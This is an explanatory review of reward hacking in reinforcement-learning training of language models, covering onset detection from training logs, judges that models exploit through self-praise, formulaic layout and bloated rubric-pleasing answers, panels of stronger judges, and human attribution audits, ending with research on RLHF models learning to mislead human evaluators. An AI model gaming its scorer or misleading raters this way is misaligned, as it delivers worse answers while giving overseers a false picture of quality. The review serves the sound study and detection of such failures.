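Exploitation in CHERRL began later when the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in answers that did the task well as in those that didn't, and exploitation began after step 450 on both sets of questions. The odds of the favoured words and the polite closing were roughly equal in good and bad answers, and exploitation began before step 120. Training probably produces this difference because it reinforces everything in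 a high-scoring answer. But six runs are limited evidence for this pattern, and how common a shortcut is at the start may be a poor guide to when exploitation begins. In the coding tasks that *SimHack* examined, a higher initial rate of exploitation did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset.

The model sometimes improved even though it exploited the bonus. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. Training with a bonus for particular words raised the score to only 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

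### Finding the onset from training logs

Because the researchers knew the onset, they could test whether a detector would find it. Their detector is a language-model agent that is given the questions, rubrics, answers and total score at each step, but not how much of the score is bonus. It compares early and late answers, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it began to spread. They compared this agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that read three examples, including the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

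| Run | Onset (range) | CHERRL detector | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, polite closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | missed |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | missed |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, rigid layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | missed |
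| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The CHERRL detector's estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the gradual layout run, where its estimate still fell inside the range. The simple monitor missed three of the six runs, and giving it the training score did not help. A polite closing looks harmless in a single answer, so a monitor has to compare answers from different stages of training to detect that the closing has become habitual.

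One version of the detector located the start of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but misidentified the shortcut as a formatting template. The test included only runs in which the model exploited the bonus, so it did not measure the false alarm rate. A developer who runs such a detector on ordinary training logs would need to know that rate.

### Judges that write their verdicts

Many training judges now give their verdict in text, sometimes after reasoning, instead of producing only a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such judges on short stories. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It relabelled pairs of stories, and the researchers trained smaller judges on these labels. They then used the smaller judges to train the policies.

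The researchers measured progress with Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. In one run, the policy and the reasoning judge used to train it each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under the training judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating under the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. These ratings imply that the later version would beat the earlier one in about 72% of comparisons under the training judge, but in about 15% under the gold judge.

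Each judge has its own rating scale, so the difference between 1972 and 502 is meaningless, and only changes within one scale can be interpreted. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because it is measured from the highest gold rating in the run and the ratings were noisy. The policy's gold rating was 577 at step 450 and 502 ten steps later. Across eight matched settings, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, while those trained by judges that gave only a verdict lost 60.

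The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of the eight settings, the judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with a higher peak gold score. A developer who chose a training judge by its accuracy on a fixed test would often have picked the worse one. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was the problem.

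Raychev and colleagues warn that the fall from 803 to 502 is "not an identified mechanism or human-quality decline". Their gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked whether it also agreed with readers about stories generated by a policy after hundreds of training steps.

### How far to trust a declared truth

Stories can apparently get a high gold rating despite a flaw that readers would care about. In one setting where the judge gave only a verdict, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line when its gold rating was highest. A different, larger judge compared stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge and preferred those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

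The original experiment includes a small example of the same weakness. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, which got 0.55. The score declared to be true was higher for the worse answer, though one riddle is little evidence about averages over many questions.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it measures the difference between the training scorer and the gold scorer but not any difference between the gold scorer and what people want. They also note that the results might not carry over to real preferences if the two scorers make similar mistakes, which the plot would not show.

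In CHERRL, Wang, Hao and colleagues checked the clean score by grading answers from 24 sampled training steps themselves. Their grades differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the size of the gap they used to date the onset. Small changes in the clean score are therefore weak evidence about quality. The dates aren't affected, because the bonus is known exactly.

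These experiments are therefore best at showing how the scorer's score and the true score diverge, such as how a better scorer delays the peak in the true score, or how a feature that happens to accompany good answers becomes more common. They can't show whether the score in a particular product is sound, because α, β and the scorer's biases are unknown there. A developer can't use a curve fitted to GPT-3 models to choose a safe stopping point for a different scorer.

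Some tasks have answer keys, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a score to treat as the truth. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal reasoning model whose training score rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a small change in the model was again enough to do harm. Open-ended answers usually have no key, so auditors of real systems often compare the training score with scores from a panel of stronger judges.

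## Re-scoring the same outputs with stronger judges

Developers who train a model on open-ended medical or scientific questions often use a separate rubric for each question, with a weight on every criterion. For a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a rubric shown in *Rubric Dropout* asks for the range of 1 to 4 years, for a reason why older children rarely get the injury, and for an answer that leaves out unrelated treatment details, among other things. A language model, the training judge, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is

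score = weight of the criteria marked as met / weight of all criteria

An answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2 scores 0.8.

This score can mislead in two ways. The judge may accept a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important, in which case even a perfect judge would give a poor answer a high score. An auditor can check for the first problem by having better judges mark the same answers against the same rubric, but has to have the answers judged without the rubric to find the second. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did both.

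### Weak and strong training judges

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones. The reference panel, which was not used in training, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, models from three different companies.

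Before training, both judges marked the base model's answers to 1,000 questions in each subject. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Wrong acceptances matter most because training reinforces the answers that receive them. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 19.8% of the science criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, so a model could exploit most of its errors. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted 5.5%.

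### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test questions per subject, and both the training judge and the panel marked the answers. The researchers then looked only at *newly credited* criteria, which the training judge accepted at that step but not 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

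Here is an invented case with ten criteria of equal weight.

| Criterion | Training judge, 25 steps ago | Training judge, now | Panel members who accept it now | Newly credited? | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | met | met | 3 | no | no |
| 2 | met | met | 0 | no | no |
| 4 | met | not met | 1 | no | no |
| 5, 6 | not met | met | 0 | yes | yes |
| 7 | not met | met | 1 | yes | no |
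| 8, 9 | not met | met | 3 | yes | no |
| 10 | not met | not met | 0 | no | no |

The training score rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Five criteria are newly credited and the whole panel rejects two of them, so the exploitation rate is 40%. The panel also rejects criterion 2, but it doesn't count because the model already had credit for it. Criterion 7 doesn't count because one panel member accepts it; a majority rule would raise the rate to 60%. Because the rate is weighted, giving criterion 5 a weight of 3 would make the rate 4/7, or 57%.

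Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, so using a larger model did not prevent the problem.

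Because the rate is a share of new credits, it can rise without any increase in exploitation. For example, if a model earns six deserved credits and four undeserved ones early in training, the rate is 40%, but it rises to 67% if the model later earns only two deserved credits and still four undeserved ones. Something similar probably happened in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel's own score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Some verdicts also flip at random between checkpoints as the answers vary, which adds new credits that training did not cause. The rise over time and the difference between the two judges are therefore better evidence than the level of the rate.

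Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The base model scored 0.214. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell back to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The researchers report that the weak-judge model lost 25% of its earlier gain, though their published scores imply about 19%. That model still ended up better than the base model by this measure, but stopping at step 200 would have been best.

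### What the judges wrongly accepted

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They sorted the cases into three types, which the rubric on nursemaid's elbow can illustrate:

- *Partial satisfaction* (36.0%): the criterion asks for the usual age range and a reason for it, and the judge accepts an answer that gives only the range.
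- *Implicit content treated as explicit* (34.6%): the criterion asks for a statement that the injury is very rare after age 7. The answer mentions that ligaments strengthen with age, and the judge infers the rest.
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%): the criterion asks for one particular claim, and the judge accepts a related claim or a general remark on the topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. If that holds elsewhere, a developer could learn which shortcuts to expect by checking the judge's errors on the base model's answers. But the proportions may partly reflect the method. GPT-5.4, which was also on the panel, described each case and was instructed to name a structural requirement that the training judge had failed to enforce. Those instructions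 gave it little opportunity to conclude that the panel was wrong.

### A warning sign inside the trained model

Having three leading models mark every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a signal that needs no panel. For their *self-internalization gap*, the model writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its instructions. They then compare the probability that the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric:

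gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Both averages are per token. If they are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. If the first figure later improves to −1.1 and the second stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.2. A gap close to zero means the model writes much the same answers with or without the rubric.

In each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop the weak-judge runs early.

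The method works only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's scores they were. Even the base model scored 0.75 on medical questions when it had the rubric, about twice the best score the weak-judge run reached without it.

Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is more convincing than the correlations. Stopping at the gap's peak also had only a modest practical benefit. In the weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, it lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, while training to the end lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Because the rubric defines the target, the gap can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

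### The same judges without the rubric

For their second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the panel of three judges but removed the rubric. They compared the base model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge, where exploitation had been low. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. Both methods produced a clear winner by majority vote on 432 questions. On 304 of those, the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it.

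The rubric-free judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated the exercise on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
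| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

A stronger training judge reduced the damage. Overall ratings fell by about 2.3 points in medicine and 1.7 in science with the weak judge, compared with about 1.0 and 0.3 with the strong one. But even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

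The HealthBench result weakens the case for relying on that benchmark as an independent check. This model's score on HealthBench's own rubrics rose by nearly half, from 0.214 to 0.316, but without the rubrics the panel rated its answers to HealthBench questions slightly worse than the base model's. The weak judge's errors had shown up on HealthBench because the benchmark came with new rubrics and another grader. This second problem did not, probably because HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward an answer for what it contains.

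Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this emphasis is the cause. In the medical training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might become misleading or bloated. After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, but the share it met of the criteria penalising errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It met 60.4% of the criteria requiring safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, and its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight penalises errors and unwanted content, the ratings fell less. That fits the explanation, but the researchers did not test it by changing the weights and training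 again.

The rubric-free ratings are also biased, in this case toward shorter answers. Factual correctness is scored by the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so longer answers tend to lose points even if the proportion of false claims stays the same. Across checkpoints, answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01). Some of the fall in factual correctness may therefore be another effect of length. The fall could still matter to readers, because someone who acts on medical advice is probably worse off with five false claims than with two, however many true ones surround them.

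More accurate scoring against the same rubric could not have revealed the loss, whatever its exact size. As long as the panel used the rubric, it approved of the trained model, so a stronger judge applying a flawed rubric can't show that training improved the answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) concludes that developers should repair rubrics before training, because existing remedies act during training and leave the flaws in place.

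### A second judge on unfamiliar questions

*Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered questions from benchmarks outside the training material, and both GPT-4o-mini and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers against those benchmarks' own rubrics. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it is too expensive to score every answer during training but affordable for occasional checks.

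In the medical run mentioned earlier, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same questions climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A developer who watched only the training questions would have seen no sign of trouble, because the training judge's scores on them late in the runs were 98% in medicine and about 95% in science.

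Almost all of the errors were criteria that GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted. At step 600, it accepted 87.7% of the medical criteria, and Claude rejected nearly half of those. Only 2.5% of the criteria were ones that Claude accepted and GPT-4o-mini rejected.

Claude may be too strict, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, not make it fall as the other one rises. A bias that grows during training could make it fall, for instance if Claude marks formulaic answers too harshly and the model writes more and more of them. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and point to the answers themselves, where the decline is visible without a second judge. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

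The remedy the paper is named after removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so no single criterion is rewarded every time. All answers to a question in that step are scored with the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison between them fair. With about half the criteria removed, the average score Claude gave over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, and 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4%. The score on the training questions hardly changed.

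However, most of the gap between the judges remained. Nearly every setting was also run only once. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions. With half the criteria removed, it scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, while ordinary training scored 23.2%. Medical gains of two or three points could therefore be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the seven-point gain in science.

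### Changing the answer instead of the judge

In an *evaluator stress test*, the auditor keeps the same judge but changes something in the answer that should not affect its score, such as the layout, and checks whether the score changes. If an answer loses many points when its headings and bold type are removed but its content stays the same, the judge was rewarding the layout. Unlike a panel, this test doesn't need a better judge, but the auditor has to guess which features to change and make sure the changes don't affect the meaning.

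The published accuracy figures for this method warrant caution. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reported a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, meaning that about 78 of every 100 flagged cases were real and about 82 of every 100 real cases were flagged. But these figures came from six detectors that looked for signs such as sudden jumps in reward and altered no outputs. A later version, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), gives the same two figures for stress tests on reinforcement-learning tasks.

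The earlier experiments also used video games, simulated robots and similar environments, where the experimenters could define a true objective. Two of the six detectors compare the training score with that objective, which an auditor of open-ended answers can't do. Precision also depends on how common exploitation is, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false in a system that rarely exploits its score.

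### Errors that judges share

A panel adds the most information when its members make different mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Averaging over more judges reduces the noise, but a bias they all share stays in the average. A common formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

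where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened on fewer than one.

Judges from different developers help somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data with 21 combinations of model and prompt, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it still did better than any single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when they were unanimous, and that changing the model family, prompt style or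 training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

With a correlation of 0.34, a panel of three would count as 3 / 1.68, or about 1.8, independent votes. That correlation comes from product data, so it is only a rough guide to medical and scientific rubrics. Still, it weakens Mahmoud and colleagues' claim that their exploitation rates are lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections. If all three judges read a criterion too strictly, a unanimous rejection can be wrong, and the true rate could be lower than the reported one.

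They did compare the panel with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as passed or failed. The table gives each grader's macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies passes and how well it identifies fails. A perfect grader would score 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
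| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The researchers note that the panel members' scores are in the range of agreement between human graders on similar tasks. By this measure the panel is better than the weak training judge but hardly better than the strong one, so some of the 15% to 28% exploitation under the strong judge may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The results for the weak judge are more reliable because the panel is more accurate than that judge and the gap grew during training.

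However, the experts marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo rather than from a model trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge. They also marked only individual criteria, so the more troubling of the two results, the panel's preference for the base model when it judged without the rubric, has not yet been compared with human judgments.

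## Human judgments of whether sources support answers

Judging models can miss the same errors as each other and the training judge, so auditors of faithfulness usually treat human verdicts as the best gold measure available. In a human attribution audit, people read sentences from the base and trained models alongside the sources and decide whether the sources support each sentence, without knowing which model wrote it. Human verdicts are expensive, so most audits are small and can detect only fairly large changes. People also make mistakes, and training can make those mistakes more common.

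### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) have raters decide whether a statement is *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). A statement s is AIS if the system provides a source P and a typical reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

Sentences in an answer usually depend on their context, so raters judge whether the source supports what a sentence means in that context. For example, if the question is how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, "He was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. If the context doesn't make the meaning clear, the sentence fails and raters don't check it against the source.

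Suppose the source says that Harrison was born on 25 February 1943, was the Beatles' lead guitarist, and released his debut solo album, "Wonderwall Music", in November 1968.

| Sentence in the answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He was 25 years old. | Supported | The age follows from the two dates. |
| It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles. | Not supported | The source calls it Harrison's debut and doesn't mention albums by the others. |
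| The band was The Beatles. | Uninterpretable | The user asked about his age, and it is unclear which band the sentence means. |

Raters judge whether the source supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. A true sentence therefore fails if the source leaves the fact out, and a false one passes if the source contains the same false claim, though raters who know it is false may reject it anyway. Rashkin and colleagues also told their raters to fail any output that was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed a small detail.

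### Running the audit

The auditor picks questions that were not used in training and gives the base model and the trained model the same questions, passages and instructions. A program splits the answers into sentences, removes anything that identifies the model and shuffles the sentences. Raters see each sentence with the question and the sentences that came before it in the answer, because many sentences make no sense without them.

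The rater then judges whether the sentence is understandable, with the source hidden. Rashkin and colleagues found hiding the source essential, because people who can see it tend to use it to make sense of a vague sentence. After answering, the rater sees the source and judges whether it supports everything in the sentence, with a "no" if any detail is unsupported.

The auditor also has to decide in advance what to count. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. In the answer, citations follow the word "novel" and the book's title, but none follows "three months". An average over citations would include several that don't help the user and leave out the duration, which is what the user asked about. Counting by sentence avoids this if the auditor counts a factual sentence without a citation as a failure or reports it separately.

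Even with the models' names hidden, raters may soon be able to tell the two apart by style, for example if the trained model writes much shorter sentences. They still won't know which one the developer hopes will win.

### Why automatic checkers took over

Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each item. By the end of the study, a rating averaged 73 seconds for a conversational answer and 264 seconds for a news summary. At 73 seconds per rating, five ratings for each of 650 sentences would take 66 hours.

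An *entailment classifier*, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, needs only one pass through the source and the sentence. Wallat and colleagues note that work on citations now usually tests support with such classifiers. Small checkers then came to need so little compute that they could supply the training score itself. A checker used for training can't also be the gold measure, so the auditor again needs human judgments, at least for a sample.

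### How many sentences to check

Suppose 20% of the base model's sentences are unsupported and training has reduced this to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the auditor needs this many sentences from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two unsupported rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1056) / 0.0064, or about 325. Detecting a fall from 20% to 16% would take about 1,440, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

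The formula assumes that each sentence is an independent piece of evidence. Sentences from one answer are not, since an answer built on a misread passage is likely to contain several errors. With m sentences per answer and a correlation of r between their verdicts, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With five sentences per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the auditor needs 585 sentences from 117 answers. Taking one sentence from each of 325 answers would require fewer verdicts, but the raters would read 325 sets of passages instead of 117. When reading the passages takes most of the time, judging several sentences per answer can be faster.

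The auditor can *resample by question* to get a margin of error that allows for this. For an audit of 250 questions, a program draws 250 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It takes all the sentences each model wrote for the drawn questions, computes the difference between the models, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. Pham and colleagues use this method for their automatic measures. Resampling single sentences instead would make the interval too narrow.

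### What agreement between raters shows

Raw agreement can look impressive when it means little. If two raters each mark 5% of sentences as unsupported, entirely at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each mark 20% of sentences as unsupported would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. If each rater marks only 5% as unsupported, the same 90% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero.

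Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure for more than two raters. Again, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Among Rashkin and colleagues' raters, alpha for the support question ranged from 0.69 on news summaries to 0.79 on one set of conversations.

Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. On another set of conversational answers, alpha was 0.76 among the raters but only 0.54 between the raters and two of the paper's authors, who had judged 50 examples carefully and discussed them. The raters were usually more lenient. Several disputed answers gave a full name, such as John Mayer, where the source had only "mayer", and the raters assumed both meant the same man.

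Random mistakes make a real change look smaller, so they also raise the number of sentences needed. If raters misjudge one sentence in ten, detecting the fall from 20% to 12% takes about 670 sentences per model. Taking the majority vote of three ratings per sentence would reduce that to about 400 sentences, but would require 1,200 ratings per model instead of 670. If the mistakes are random, judging most sentences once and a subset twice to measure agreement is more efficient.

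### Combining human and machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a large set of machine labels without trusting them. The checker labels thousands of sentences, people label a small random sample of the same kind, and the auditor uses the sample to correct the checker's average:

estimate = checker's rate on the large set + (human rate − checker's rate on the sample)

Suppose the checker marks 4% of 10,000 sentences from the trained model as unsupported. In a random sample of 300 of those sentences, people mark 12% as unsupported and the checker marks 5%. The estimated share of unsupported sentences is then 4 + (12 − 5) = 11%.

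The gain in precision depends on how often the checker and the people agree about individual sentences. If they disagree on 27 of the 300 sampled sentences, with people alone rejecting 24 and the checker alone rejecting 3, the standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone. That is equivalent to having 367 human labels instead of 300. If the disagreement rate were still 9% but about a quarter of all sentences were unsupported, each human label would give as much precision as roughly two without the checker.

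The auditor has to estimate the correction separately for each model, because a model that has learned to satisfy the checker will make more errors that the checker misses. Applying the checker's error rate on the base model's sentences to both models will hide the proxy-gold gap that the audit was meant to find. Pham and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B, a judging model they kept out of training, against human judgments of sentences from two question sets. Its judgments matched people's on 85.5% of the base model's sentences and 90.8% of a trained model's, so even an independent judge may need a different correction for each model.

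### Choosing checkpoints with the human set

If a developer uses a set of human-labelled questions to choose the best of ten checkpoints saved during training, the chosen checkpoint will tend to look better than it is. Suppose 20% of the sentences each checkpoint writes are unsupported, and people label 325 sentences from each. The standard error is 2.2 points, and the lowest of ten independent measurements is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate. The chosen checkpoint will therefore appear to have a rate of about 16.6%, although it is no better than the others. In practice the error is somewhat smaller, because the checkpoints answer the same questions and so their sampling errors are correlated.

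Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the human-rated set amounts to best-of-n selection among checkpoints instead of answers, so the set becomes another training score. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh questions will remove the luck but not the raters' blind spots, so the developer also needs new raters or a different procedure. A set also becomes less reliable, though more slowly, when a team reuses it over many projects and keeps the training recipes that did well on it, so a set meant for final audits should stay out of daily development.

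### What people found after training

In an early example, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*). The training score was an entailment classifier's log-probability that the article supported the summary, combined with a KL penalty. Three people then judged whether each of 100 summaries per model was supported by its article, answering "no" for even a slight deviation.

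| Model | Supported, according to the classifier (%) | Supported, according to people (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.9 | 27.3 | 36.6 |
| Supervised training on summaries the classifier accepted | 74.5 | 31.3 | 43.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger KL penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker KL penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 38.1 |

From the base model to the last row, the classifier's figure rose by 30.7 points and the human figure by 29.3, so nearly the whole gain carried over to human readers. People still rejected over 40% of the summaries from the model in the last row, which had a training score near 95%, but the gap between their judgments and the classifier's had been almost as large before training. The run with the stronger penalty did worse by the difference-in-differences, since the classifier's figure rose by 19.2 points and the human figure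 by only 11.7.

That second result could easily be noise. Roit and colleagues give margins of about five points for each human figure, which is what 300 independent ratings would produce. But each summary received three ratings, and those are not independent. If their correlation were 0.5, the margins would be about 40% wider, and the margin on a difference between two models would be ten or eleven points. The 29-point rise is well outside even that wider margin.

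The human verdicts also revealed errors that more training on the same score could not fix. By majority vote, people rejected 39 of the best model's 100 summaries, and 28 of those added a small detail, such as a name, a number or a job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without saying what he did, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, possibly because it had already learned the facts in training, so the training score did not penalize them.

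The raters also judged whether the summaries covered the important points, and the share that passed rose from 61.6% to 78.0% even though the summaries had become shorter. An audit of support alone could not have ruled out that the model had improved its score by leaving things out. Support ratings also don't show whether a system is merely copying its source. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, people found 99.4% of the interpretable summaries from a purely extractive system fully supported, compared with 87.2% for a system that wrote its own.

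Pham and colleagues (2026) had people check sentences that a model wrote itself rather than copied. They had trained Llama-3.1-8B with a new method that gives credit only for such sentences, and only if they are supported and say more than the question. For each of 250 questions from a set not used in training, they randomly chose one such sentence from the base model and one from the trained model. Two graduate-level annotators judged 33.2% of the base model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the trained model's. Their agreement on 150 sentences that both labelled had a kappa of 0.65.

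Because both models answered the same questions, the researchers could use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the two verdicts differ. The percentages correspond to 83 unsupported sentences for one model and 62 for the other. If the verdicts differed on 65 questions, for example, the split would be 43 to 22, and 65 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly a little over 1% of the time. The reported p-value is 0.01, whereas treating the two sets of sentences as unrelated would have given about 0.04.

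The fall of 8.4 points agrees reasonably well with the judging model's estimates, in which the authored error rate on this question set fell by 10.5 points, from 27.9% before training to 17.4% after. The human estimate is rough, since with a p-value of 0.01 the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. It also covers only one model and one set of questions. The annotators also compared whole answers. They preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the base model's in 12, and the rest were ties. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

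### When training misleads the raters

Human judgments are a gold standard only while people can spot the errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can still spot them after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the training score approximates human judgments.

In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run tests. Each study used 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know which model they were judging, and they earned more money for correct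 verdicts.

Each of the three training runs used a different scorer. In the two runs on passages, one scorer was trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The third run scored programs by whether they passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves.

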